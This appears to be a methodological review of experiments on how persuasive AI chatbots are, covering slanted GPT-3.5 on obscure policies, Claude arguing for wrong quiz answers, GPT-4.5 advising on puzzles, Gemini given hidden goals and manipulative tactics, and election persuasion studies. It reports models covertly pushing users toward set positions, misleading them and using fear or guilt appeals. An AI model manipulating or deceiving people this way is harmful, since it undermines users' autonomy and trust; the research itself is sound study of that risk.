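
Fisher and colleagues had 299 Republicans and Democrats each discuss two obscure policies. The researchers expected conservatives to support one (covenant marriage or unilateralism) and liberals to support the other (keeping the Lacey Act or expanding multifamily housing zones).

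Each participant had to send at least three messages to one of three versions of GPT-3.5. The researchers instructed the conservative version to respond as "a radical right US Republican", the liberal version as a radical left Democrat, and the neutral version as a neutral citizen. They also told the slanted versions which side to take and to avoid words such as "conservative" or "liberal". Participants didn't know that the model might be slanted.

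The table compares each slanted version with the neutral one. Positive numbers mean people moved further towards the conservative position, which on the Lacey Act and housing means less support. An asterisk marks differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Participants | Slant of the model | Covenant marriage or unilateralism | Lacey Act or housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Liberal | −0.85* | 0.01 |
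| Democrats | Conservative | 0.98* | 1.44* |
| Republicans | Liberal | −0.79* | 0.20 |
| Republicans | Conservative | 0.19 | 1.42* |

These numbers come from an ordinal logistic regression, which estimates the odds that a person's opinion shifts further in one direction, so they aren't points on the agreement scale. If they are log-odds, as is usual, the 1.42 for Republicans means that the conservative version multiplied the odds of a more conservative change by about four (e^1.42 ≈ 4.1).

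Democrats moved towards conservative positions and Republicans towards liberal ones, so identifying with a party didn't stop people from being persuaded by a model that argued for the other side. But hardly anyone could have known their party's position on the Lacey Act, so this is weak evidence about whether people stay loyal to positions they know their party holds.

The coefficients are relative to the neutral version, which had itself moved both parties towards support for the Lacey Act and housing, so the liberal version had little to add. The 0.01 means that the liberal version moved Democrats about as far as neutral information did. The comparison also affects how to read the large coefficients in the same column. If neutral information raised support for the Lacey Act, the conservative version could have a large coefficient merely because it prevented that rise.

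The researchers repeated the analysis using only people with no prior knowledge and described the results as unchanged. This is nearly right, except that the liberal version's effect on Republicans was no longer statistically reliable. The coefficient was slightly larger (−0.88 instead of −0.79), so the smaller sample is the likely reason. But most people in both parties had no prior knowledge, so the two analyses mostly cover the same people. Separately analyzing those who did know something would have been a better test of whether knowledge protects people.

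Some of the initial ratings probably did not reflect actual opinions. One Republican agreed with expanding multifamily zoning, then began the conversation by asking what the term meant. After the conservative version of the AI brought up traffic, overcrowding and property values, the participant strongly disagreed with the expansion.

Only about 54 percent of people who talked to a slanted version noticed the slant. The researchers concluded that noticing it made no difference, but their analysis can't really establish this because they estimated one overall effect of noticing across both slanted versions. If noticing protects people, it should make them less liberal after the liberal version and less conservative after the conservative one, and those effects could cancel out in the overall estimate.

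### Dividing a city's budget

Fisher and colleagues also gave the same participants a task with familiar subjects, in which each played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, schools, welfare and veterans' services. Participants proposed a split, discussed it with the model and made a final decision. The researchers expected conservatives to favour public safety and veterans, and liberals to favour schools and welfare.

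Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut the share for schools by an average of 5.7 percentage points and the share for welfare by 2.7, and raised veterans' services by 5.5 and public safety by 3.0. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised schools by 5.0 and welfare by 3.4. They also cut veterans' services by 1.8 points, but that change could have been due to chance. These figures are changes from people's first proposals, not differences from the neutral version.

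So the model also influenced people on subjects they had heard of. The researchers suggested that their results challenge earlier work on how deeply held political beliefs resist change. That seems too strong. A Republican can care a great deal about the police without having a fixed idea of what percentage of an imaginary city's spare money they should get, and can lower that figure from 30 to 25 percent without giving up a principle.

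Nearly half of the participants also asked the model for its opinion on the budget, compared with about 6 percent on the obscure policies. Since the subject, the type of answer and the style of conversation all differed between the two tasks, comparing them can't show whether familiarity makes people harder to persuade.

### Quizzes with paid persuaders

A question with a right answer lets researchers measure whether persuasion leaves people better or worse informed. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz. Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions, drawn from trivia, common illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers.

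Some participants took the quiz alone, while the rest chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money for being persuasive. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question.

| Condition | Correct answers | Difference from taking the quiz alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | – |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
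| Human argued for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Human argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. These figures don't measure how much persuasion changed people's answers, because many would have chosen the same answers anyway. The differences in accuracy are a better guide to that effect.

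Claude's misleading arguments seem to have lowered accuracy more than its truthful ones raised it (15.1 points versus 12.2), but accuracy also had further to fall. People working alone got about 30 percent of the questions wrong, so truthful arguments could raise accuracy by at most about 30 points, while misleading ones could lower it by about 70. Relative to these limits, the truthful arguments had the larger effect. They removed about 41 percent of the errors (12.2/29.8), while the misleading arguments removed about 22 percent of the correct answers (15.1/70.2).

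Claude's advantage over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and then shrank by about one point per question. The decline in its influence came mainly from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. A study with only one conversation would have missed this decline. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Truthful arguments raised accuracy by 8.3 points, and misleading ones lowered it by 17.5.

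### Puzzles and initial confidence

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people how confident they were before trying to persuade them. They wrote 30 two-option questions, half on physics and the rest on probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when a person in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the water. In a pretest, people answered 47 percent of the questions correctly, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

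After answering all the questions, participants discussed five of them with an advisor, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The first four conversations gave the advisor a record of being right or wrong. The fifth, in which the advisor always disagreed with the participant, measured the advisor's influence.

For each participant, the second experiment used a question on which they had little confidence, and the third used the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence. The next table compares people who didn't find out the right answers between conversations. Movement is in points on a scale from 0 (complete certainty in one answer) to 100 (complete certainty in the other).

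| | Low-confidence question | High-confidence question |
|---|---|---|
| Average initial confidence | 23% | 95% |
| Adopted the model's answer | 89% | 44% |
| Average movement towards the model's answer | 43–46 points | 35–42 points |
| Largest movement possible for an average participant | about 62 points | about 98 points |

Confidence halved the number of people who changed their answer but only slightly reduced the average movement. A small shift can take an unsure person across the midpoint, while a confident person can move a long way without crossing it. Confident people also had much further to go. The apparent importance of confidence therefore depends on whether researchers count changed answers or measure average movement.

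The experiments differed in other ways, such as whether the model ever argued for the right answer in the final conversation, so Jones and colleagues combined suitable conversations from all four. Among people who started with the right answer, they estimated that the model persuaded 82 percent of those who were 50 percent confident and 60 percent of those who were 90 percent confident. Among people who started with the wrong answer, the estimates were 83 and 77 percent.

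Confidence protected right answers more than wrong ones, so a rating of certainty doesn't by itself show how hard someone will be to persuade. Perhaps people who were confident and right often knew something that helped them spot a bad argument. But the model also had better arguments when it was correcting a mistake, so confident people with wrong answers faced a stronger case.

Telling participants whether they had been right had a large effect on persuasion. In the first experiment, they received this feedback after each conversation. A model that had been wrong four times in a row then persuaded 61 percent of them, compared with 95 percent for a model that had been right every time. In the second experiment, participants received no feedback, and the figures were 89 and 90 percent. Such feedback may never be available on a policy question, because the question may have no agreed answer.

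In the third experiment, a full conversation persuaded 42 percent of participants, while a one-line message naming the supposed correct answer persuaded only 17 percent, which suggests that people weren't simply accepting whatever a machine recommended. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won agreement 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for human advisors.

Participants moved by as much as 48 points on average in some conditions, compared with 5 to 15 in most AI persuasion studies. Jones and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the model always disagreeing with the participant in the final conversation. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, people moved 53 points towards the model when it disagreed with them, but 8 points away when it agreed, since they had little room to move further towards it. The researchers also described the model as an "advisor", and participants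 earned nothing for correct answers, so they may have been less careful than Liu and colleagues' quiz takers.

### Corrections, values and loyalty

False beliefs about puzzles are easy to correct. Jones and colleagues gave participants all the questions and answers at the end. If the model had persuaded someone that moving a rock from a canoe to the bottom of a pool raises the water level, that person could learn that the level falls, and why. In the canoe, the rock displaces its own weight in water, but at the bottom it displaces only its own volume, which is less water. Forecasts are harder to correct because nobody can give the answer until the event has happened.

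Fisher and colleagues could tell participants that the model might have been slanted, and offered to delete their data, but they had no way to give anyone the correct opinion of covenant marriage. Participants who had never heard of it also had no earlier opinion to go back to. If they keep the view they formed with a slanted model, the experiment has influenced a real political opinion, which is one reason influence over emerging issues matters in itself.

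Puzzles are poor substitutes for political beliefs for the same reasons that they are easy to correct. Changing one's mind about whether the water rises in a puzzle about a canoe doesn't conflict with anyone's values, and no group expects its members to give a particular answer. Liu and colleagues note that their quiz takers risked little socially by changing an answer. Their conspiracy questions were closer to identity, but the researchers paid participants for correct answers, which gave participants a reason to put loyalty aside. Jones and colleagues expect their findings to apply to similar reasoning questions but are unsure about politics and ethics.

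Obscure policies involve values; covenant marriage, for example, touches on people's views of divorce. Such policies are therefore probably a better guide to political persuasion than puzzles, even though people know equally little about both.

The sizes of the shifts can't be compared directly across these studies because Fisher and colleagues measured the effect of a slant relative to neutral information, while Liu and colleagues measured the effect of a conversation relative to working alone. A policy experiment with both neutral-conversation and no-conversation conditions would separate the effect of learning about an issue from the effect of hearing one side of it. If the researchers also asked people beforehand how certain they were, as Jones and colleagues did, they could check whether confident opinions about policy change as readily as confident answers to puzzles.

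## Invented products, policies and facts as targets

Someone who discusses covenant marriage with a chatbot may already have heard arguments about it, can look it up, and ends the study with an opinion about a real law. A researcher can avoid these problems by inventing the subject. Participants can't have heard the arguments before, so pretreatment can't mask part of the effect. They have no outside source to check, and the researcher decides every fact they start with, as Fabrigar and Petty did with the lemphur. Any opinion they form is about something that doesn't exist, and the debriefing tells them so, though the belief may persist.

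Invented targets rarely have these advantages in full. Participants asked about an invented investment fund may already have firm views on the technology companies it would invest in, or on gambling with savings. Researchers usually have to deceive participants too. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in their finance studies that they were testing a new investment platform, and offered those in the health studies a trial of a supplement that didn't exist. Researchers could admit that the product is imaginary, but participants would then have less reason to care about it.

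### Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India. The policy studies used real proposals, such as ending federal funding for the American broadcasters NPR and PBS, while the finance and health studies used fictitious funds and supplements. The studies used the same model and much the same procedure for all three subjects, so their results can be compared across real and invented targets.

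In the finance studies, British and American participants divided an imaginary 1,000 pounds or dollars between two funds. The Global Market Fund tracked 500 large companies and might gain 8 percent in a good year or lose 2 percent in a bad one. The Future Innovation Fund invested in robotics, AI and space companies and might gain or lose 25 percent or more.

A control group of about a third of the participants read six of the slanted information cards. Another third talked to a version of Gemini with a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund, and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The rest talked to a version with instructions to pursue its goal through manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

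The researchers measured belief by counting flipped and strengthened views. A view counted as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The researchers also offered everyone two chances to act. The first was free, and involved signing a petition or asking to consult a financial or health adviser. In the second, participants could donate their bonus payment to a non-profit, stake it on their investment strategy or exchange it for a trial of the supplement.

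The table gives the odds of each outcome after a conversation, divided by the odds after reading the cards. A value of 1 means the conversation and the cards did equally well, and an asterisk marks differences unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Version of Gemini | Invented funds | Real policies | Invented supplements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened view | Manipulative | 4.76* | 1.46* | 1.04 |
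| Strengthened view | Hidden goal only | 3.53* | 1.39* | 0.73* |
| Flipped view | Manipulative | 3.44* | 2.10* | 1.42* |
| Flipped view | Hidden goal only | 3.05* | 1.83* | 0.79 |
| Free action | Manipulative | 1.20 | 1.34* | 1.07 |
| Free action | Hidden goal only | 1.16 | 1.25* | 1.05 |
| Action with money | Manipulative | 1.52* | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| Action with money | Hidden goal only | 1.38* | 1.25 | 1.02 |

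The largest figure, 4.76, is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that 4.76 times as many people strengthened their view. Of those who talked to the manipulative version about funds, 316 (49%) strengthened their view and 328 didn't, which gives odds of 0.96. Among the card readers, 99 (17%) did and 489 didn't, which gives odds of 0.20.

On both measures of belief, the conversations changed beliefs about the invented funds most and beliefs about the invented supplements least, with the real policies in between. So whether a target is invented can't by itself explain how much people's beliefs change.

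The free actions don't follow the same order, because only the policies had a reliable effect on them. In the finance studies, the free action was asking for a professional's help in applying the strategy to one's own savings. About 20 percent of people who talked to the manipulative version did so, compared with 17 percent of card readers. So a large shift in imaginary money came with little or no increase in willingness to act with real money. This is weak evidence, though, because people may also ask for an adviser out of doubt.

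Participants' decisions about money are hard to compare across topics. British and American participants who staked their bonus could double it but lose only half, and 52 percent of card readers across the finance studies took the gamble. Only about 10 percent of card readers gave up money for a supplement, and 12 percent donated to a non-profit.

### Why the funds and supplements differed

Akbulut and colleagues offer three possible explanations: more persuasive cards in the health studies, safety guardrails that held Gemini back on health, and deeper engagement with the technical details of investing. The raw percentages show how much the cards mattered.

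| Outcome | Target | After cards | After manipulative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened view | Invented funds | 17% | 49% |
| Strengthened view | Real policies | 47% | 56% |
| Strengthened view | Invented supplements | 58% | 59% |
| Flipped view | Invented funds | 35% | 65% |
| Flipped view | Real policies | 31% | 49% |
| Flipped view | Invented supplements | 46% | 55% |

People who talked to the manipulative version strengthened their views more often on supplements than on funds. The odds ratio for supplements is close to 1 because the cards did almost as well. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards were more persuasive because of their format. They contained supposed reviews from a focus group, such as one from a user who fell asleep in 15 minutes, while the fund cards gave analysts' opinions and the policy cards summarized search results.

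Another possible cause of the low figure for the fund cards is that some investors have learned to spread their risk. Someone who had split their money 60–40 had to move to at least 80–20 to count as strengthening, and these investors may hold back from that even if they find the cards convincing. A person who prefers one sleeping tablet has no similar reason to stay near the middle of the scale.

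The guardrails could explain why the version with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at strengthening views on supplements. Akbulut and colleagues think the guardrails may have made Gemini stick closely to the information in its instructions. Participants rated how knowledgeable this version seemed at 2.8 out of 5 on supplements, compared with 4.1 on funds and 4.3 on policies, and found it more repetitive and less helpful on health.

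Using an invented supplement may have contributed to this. Gemini had no information about it beyond its description, and this version was not supposed to make anything up. For policies it could use real evidence, and for funds it could at least discuss how stock markets have behaved. If models persuade largely by making many factual claims, fully controlling the facts may also remove much of what makes them persuasive.

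Conversation may have helped people engage with the funds' technical details more than the cards did. It would have that advantage on difficult subjects whether they were real or invented. But the subject, the cards and whether the target was invented all changed together, so the evaluation can't show how much each contributed. To separate them, researchers could present the supplement cards as analysts' opinions and the fund cards as customer reviews, or have Gemini argue about a real supplement and an invented one with the same properties.

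Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results on any one of the three subjects didn't predict results on the others well, and recommend testing a model on the subjects people will use it for. Indian participants strengthened their views on policies and health less often than British and American participants did, but were more willing to act on them. The researchers used different policies in India, such as replacing farm subsidies with cash payments, so the difference on policies could come from the country, the topic or both. An invented product could avoid this problem, because researchers can describe the same one in every country.

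The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the conversations about real policies, so the evaluation didn't measure process harm for the invented funds and supplements. In the policy conversations, these tactics appeared in 30.3 percent of the manipulative version's replies and 8.8 percent of the other version's, yet the two versions changed people's views about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, perhaps partly because Gemini used them more on people who were already resisting. A language model did the counting, and it was much less accurate on borderline examples than on clear ones.

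### What does an answer about an unknown thing measure?

Before talking to Gemini, participants rated their preference between two supplements they had known about for perhaps a minute. Political scientists have long argued about whether answers like this express an opinion. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse examined interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered at random.

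Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and answered anyway. Such answers became known as "non-attitudes". He proposed a model in which some people have a fixed opinion on an issue and everyone else answers at random. If *s* is the share of people with a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side twice is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

Setting this to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.3, so seven people in ten would have no opinion. Even three consistent answers would be poor evidence of a real opinion. A quarter of the people answering at random would take the same side all three times by chance. They would be 17.5% of all respondents (0.7/4 = 0.175) and more than a third of those who answered consistently (0.175/(0.3 + 0.175) = 0.37).

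The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The fit was poorer on less abstract questions, and Converse supposed that a small number of people had genuinely changed their minds about those.

Smith's *Nonattitudes* (1981) reviews the objections. Christopher Achen, for example, reanalyzed the same interviews and blamed imprecise questions rather than respondents' lack of opinions. But people who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much steadier answers to the same questions, which suggests that the wording wasn't the whole problem. Smith thinks people fall on a continuum from having no attitude to having a settled one, which seems more plausible than two separate groups.

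Non-attitudes that produce random answers can't explain the large effect on the invented funds. People who answer at random cross the midpoint equally often whether they read cards or talk to Gemini, so they push the odds ratio towards 1. Answers that follow whatever hints are available are a bigger problem, and surveys about things that don't exist suggest that they are common.

The best-known example is George Bishop's survey in the Cincinnati area, which asked whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. No such act existed, but about a third of respondents took a side. According to *Other problems with polls*, no more than 10 percent did so when they could say they had no opinion. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) later ran experiments with three fictitious issues. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, they attributed such answers largely to the pressure to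 answer that interviewers create by how they ask a question and how they handle a "don't know".

A scale from 0 to 100 creates the same pressure if it has no "don't know" option. Akbulut and colleagues grouped people who started at exactly 50 with those who could strengthen a view, so a person who had no preference at the start and moved to 75 in the model's direction would count as having strengthened a belief.

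People usually have some basis for their answers to questions about things they don't know. Smith describes a survey that asked about the Monetary Control Act, an obscure banking law. Many respondents seem to have supported it because they guessed from its name that it would curb inflation, so their answers reflected a real attitude towards inflation. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* found something similar with the USA Patriot Act, a real law that few people knew much about. In its experiments, simple changes in the wording of the question produced very different levels of support.

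A short factual quiz about politics is a better way to screen out people who give opinions on invented issues than a question about their interest in politics. In a British survey, Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give such opinions, especially if they had just been asked about that interest. People who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to.

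Participants in an AI experiment usually know more about the target than Bishop's respondents, who knew only the name of the act. Akbulut and colleagues described each supplement's benefits and side effects before asking for a rating, so someone who drives to work early had a reason to choose the sleeping tablet less likely to leave them groggy. A first rating made this way is a real preference, though a very new one. Researchers who invent a target should probably always describe it before asking for the first rating, since otherwise participants first learn about it from a message meant to persuade them.

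### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants may also work out the purpose of an experiment and answer in a way that helps to confirm its hypothesis, which is called a demand effect. This seems especially likely with invented claims, because participants can agree with them without giving up anything they care about.

The best evidence from ordinary survey experiments is reassuring about demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. This didn't change the results, and even paying people to answer as expected didn't produce a consistent demand effect. They included at least one invented target, a hypothetical country that they described to some participants as a democracy and to others as a non-democracy.

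Participants may have ignored the information. The political scientist Gaurav Sood raised this objection, which the 2019 blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* discusses. If Sood is right, the reassurance may not extend to AI experiments, because people who have to exchange at least five messages with a chatbot are probably paying more attention than people clicking through a survey, and would almost certainly notice which side the chatbot is on.

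In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) offer a way to estimate how large demand effects could be. They deliberately changed what participants in 11 standard tasks believed about the researchers' aims, and used the resulting changes in behaviour to bound these effects. The bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

To compare this with the Gemini results, we can convert their odds ratios to rough equivalents in standard deviations. A common method is to multiply the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, or about 0.55. For the manipulative version, this gives effects of about 0.86 on strengthening for funds, 0.21 on strengthening for policies and 0.19 on flipping for supplements. A demand effect of 0.13 would be a small part of the funds effect but more than half of each of the other two. Demand probably contributed less than that, because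 the card readers could also tell which side their cards favoured, so some of the demand effect should cancel out.

Asking for the same rating before and after a conversation might make the study's purpose more obvious to participants. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers could largely dismiss this worry. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey takers. Many AI researchers recruit from similar pools, so the finding may apply better to their studies than to surveys of the general public.

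Researchers can test whether demand effects are equally large for real and invented claims. They could tell a random half of participants that they expect the chatbot to be persuasive and the other half that they expect it to fail, then have each participant discuss either a real policy or an invented product with it. If the stated expectation changed answers about the product much more than answers about the policy, demand effects would account for part of any difference in measured persuasion between the two.

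### Do invented claims exaggerate influence?

Even sincere answers about an invented claim might exaggerate a model's influence. Participants have never defended an imaginary supplement to friends or tied it to their moral views, so they can accept an argument for it without giving anything up. Kinder (2006), in *Belief systems today*, argues that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much attention as non-attitudes. An experiment about an invented product leaves out most of that conviction. Participants also start with little information about the product, and in the updating model this alone produces a larger shift.

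In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues distinguish between three choices that researchers often treat as one: whether a situation is hypothetical, whether the people or countries in it are real, and how much background participants receive. In their survey experiments, presenting a situation as hypothetical made little difference, while the identity of the people or countries mattered in some situations. Adding background detail reduced the treatment effects.

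The finding on hypothetical situations suggests that people aren't easier to persuade of a claim merely because it is made up. But given the finding on detail, Gemini's arguments would probably have had less effect in the finance studies if participants had known more about each fund. Participants learned what each fund bought and how much it might gain or lose, while a real investor would also see fees, past performance and the opinions of people they know.

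The reply from Brutger and colleagues also applies better to invented policies than to invented products. Someone who opposes military intervention can oppose it in an invented country for the same reasons as in a real one, so a hypothetical political scenario still engages their values. With products, few people have values that would lead them to prefer one invented sleeping tablet to another.

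An invented policy can even engage party loyalty. Jonathan Jones reported in the *Spectator* on a British YouGov poll about repealing an invented law. Without a party label, 12 percent of Labour voters supported repeal and 11 percent opposed it. When told that the Conservatives supported repeal, 10 percent of Labour voters supported it and 24 percent opposed it. When told that Labour supported it, 19 percent were in favor and 4 percent were opposed. Adding a few words about a party's position shifted the answers, but the effect was limited, since most Labour voters still gave no opinion.

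Researchers could test how much the fictional setting matters by having a model argue for police use of live facial recognition. They would tell some participants that the proposal comes from their own local force and others that it comes from the force of an invented town. Half of each group would also learn that their party opposes it. The arguments and the values at stake would be the same in both places. If both groups changed their views by about the same amount, the invented town would be a reasonable substitute for the real one on that subject. If participants changed their views more when the town was invented, the difference would show how much the fictional setting had exaggerated the model's influence.

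## Experiments that compare weak and strong opinions directly

The effect of opinion strength is hard to judge by comparing separate studies, because they also differ in their models, scales and control groups. Testing weak and strong opinions in the same experiment solves part of this problem. Few AI researchers have done so, and their results differ on how much less people with strong opinions change their views.

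### Debates on thirty topics

Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate political and social questions with either GPT-4 or another participant. To choose the questions, they started with 60 topics and had 20 people rate their agreement with each one from 1 to 5. They defined a topic's strength, *S*, as the average distance of these ratings from the midpoint, 3:

*S* = (|3 − *A*₁| + |3 − *A*₂| + … + |3 − *A*₂₀|) / 20

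Here *A*₁ is the first rater's agreement, *A*₂ the second's, and so on. If ten raters choose 1 and ten choose 5, *S* is 2, the highest possible value. If ten choose 2 and ten choose 4, *S* is 1.

The researchers removed the ten topics with the most one-sided answers, then the 20 that raters considered hardest to debate. They sorted the remaining 30 by *S* into three groups of ten.

| Group | Examples |
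|---|---|
| Low strength | Keeping the penny, legal abortion, voting rights for felons |
| Medium strength | Animal research, military aid to Ukraine, free public college |
| High strength | School uniforms, a basic income, race in college admissions |

Participants rated their agreement with a proposition, and then the researchers randomly assigned them a side to argue. Each side wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion over about ten minutes, and participants then rated their agreement again. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

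Participants had 81.2 percent higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent when that opponent was GPT-4 with these personal details than when it was a human without them (95 percent confidence interval 26.0 to 160.7 percent). When GPT-4 didn't have the details, the odds were 21.9 percent higher than with a human, a difference that could have been due to chance.

On the high-strength topics, the estimate for GPT-4 with personal details was 64.2 percent, with an interval from −14.7 to +216.1 percent. This result was not statistically significant, while the results for the low- and medium-strength topics were. This difference in significance does not show that GPT-4 loses its advantage when people have strong opinions.

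The high-strength group contained only a third of the debates, so its estimate is much less precise. The loss of precision is easiest to see in log-odds:

| | Odds ratio | Log-odds | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 1.812 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| High-strength topics | 1.642 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. If opinion strength made no difference, and the true effect on the high-strength topics was 0.59, the same as the overall estimate, that effect would be only 1.8 times the standard error of 0.33. An experiment of this size would then produce a non-significant result more than half the time.

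To find out whether strength matters, we need to compare the groups directly. If we treat the overall result as a precision-weighted average of the groups, GPT-4's advantage on the low- and medium-strength topics together is roughly 89 percent. The odds ratio on those topics is then about 1.15 times the one on high-strength topics, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 times as large. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4's advantage was larger on the weaker or the stronger topics.

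The choice of analysis also affected which results were significant. In the analysis Salvi and colleagues originally planned, which excluded human opponents who knew personal details, GPT-4 with those details had a significant advantage in all three groups.

Even a clear difference between the groups would not have shown that people with strong opinions change them less, because the percentages compare GPT-4 with human opponents on the same kind of topic. If strong opinions made GPT-4 and the humans less persuasive to the same degree, GPT-4's relative advantage would stay the same. The topic groups are also a poor guide to which opinions are entrenched, since abortion is in the lowest group.

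The original article reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal details than without them. In *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues revised this comparison to a 48.7 percent increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent. That interval includes zero, so the difference could have been due to chance.

### Who changed their rating

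The working paper, based on the first 820 participants, has a more useful comparison for choosing target claims. Salvi and colleagues looked at which participants changed their rating in either direction. Those who started one point from neutral had 73 percent higher odds of changing than those who started at neutral. Participants who started at either end of the scale were about as likely to change as those who started at neutral.

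This doesn't fit the idea that people become steadily harder to move as their ratings become more extreme. But not every change in either direction was persuasion, because some participants moved further towards the side they had been arguing.

How much people knew about a topic seemed to matter more. Each additional point in the raters' average knowledge of a topic, on a five-point scale, was associated with 73 percent lower odds that a participant would change their rating. This is consistent with prior information making people harder to persuade. But it is only a correlation across 30 topics, and better-known topics may differ from obscure ones in other ways.

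Arguing a side probably influenced participants too. In the debates between humans, they moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's position, perhaps because they had just written arguments against it. After debating GPT-4 when it had their personal details, they moved an average of 0.14 points towards its position. Most people who talk to a chatbot haven't just spent four minutes writing the case for one side, so this design may understate how far the same arguments would move them.

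### Presidential candidates and psychedelics

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion on national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and on Question 4, a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize and regulate some psychedelic substances. The measure was less polarized than the US presidential race and probably much less familiar.

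In the election experiments, participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100. They then chose the policy issue that mattered most to their vote or, in half of the American conversations, the personal quality that mattered most in a candidate. A model argued for one candidate over three rounds, starting from what the participant had written about that issue or quality. In the Massachusetts experiment, participants rated their support for the measure from 0 to 100, explained their view, and talked with a model about it.

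The table shows the difference between the groups after the conversation, in points, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The Canadian and Polish figures come from the standard version of the model. The full experiments had 1,530 and 2,118 participants, many of whom talked to versions with other instructions.

| Target | People | Groups compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential candidates | 2,306 | Pro-Trump and pro-Harris models | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
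| Canadian party leaders | 766 | Pro-Poilievre and pro-Carney models | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Polish presidential candidates | 523 | Pro-Nawrocki and pro-Trzaskowski models | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Psychedelics, initial support from 20 to 80 | 193 | "Yes" and "no" models | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Psychedelics, initial support below 20 | 99 | "Yes" model and control | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Psychedelics, initial support above 80 | 209 | "No" model and control | 5.6 (2.3 to 8.9) |

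The first four rows compare two models that pushed people in opposite directions, so each model accounts for only part of the difference. In Canada, for example, people moved about 4.6 points towards Mark Carney after talking to the model that supported him, and about 5.2 points towards Pierre Poilievre after talking to the one that supported Poilievre. The last two rows compare a persuasive model with a control conversation, so they show a push in only one direction.

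Among people with moderate views, the difference on psychedelics was almost eight times as large as the difference on the US candidates. Polarization may explain some of this gap, but the two experiments differed in several other ways:

- **Prior information.** Voters had heard about Donald Trump for years, and a reviewer in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* pointed out that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics. Most people had probably heard few arguments about Question 4.
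- **Directness.** The model argued about the ballot measure itself. In the election experiments, it had to change people's overall preference between two candidates by discussing one issue or personal quality.
- **Importance.** Participants in the election experiments chose the subject that mattered most to them. Another reviewer warned that people might have especially firm opinions on such issues, and that the issues might be closely tied to a party.
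- **Starting positions.** The figure of 22.7 leaves out everyone who began near either end of the scale, but the election figures include them.

The Canadian and Polish results also make it hard to attribute the gap to polarization alone. The targets there were national politicians too, but the differences were more than three times as large as in the United States. The subject of the conversation may explain some of this. Everyone in Canada and Poland discussed policy, and the researchers' regression implies a difference of about 3.8 points when Americans discussed policy, compared with about 2 points when they discussed a candidate's personal qualities. The experiments also used different sets of models. Familiarity could be another reason, since Carney had become his party's leader only weeks before the Canadian election.

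### Moderate and extreme views on the same measure

The Massachusetts experiment allows a better comparison within a single issue. Assuming the models arguing for and against the measure were equally persuasive, each moved people with moderate views by about 11.4 points. Strong opponents moved by 14.8 points when a model argued for the measure, while strong supporters moved by 5.6 points when a model argued against it. So people with extreme views didn't consistently move less than people with moderate ones.

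Lack of room on the scale can't explain the difference between opponents and supporters, because both groups had at least 80 points of room in the direction of the argument. The model's arguments for legalization may have been better than its arguments against it, or supporters may have known more about the subject. The difference is also on the edge of statistical significance, so it could be due to chance.

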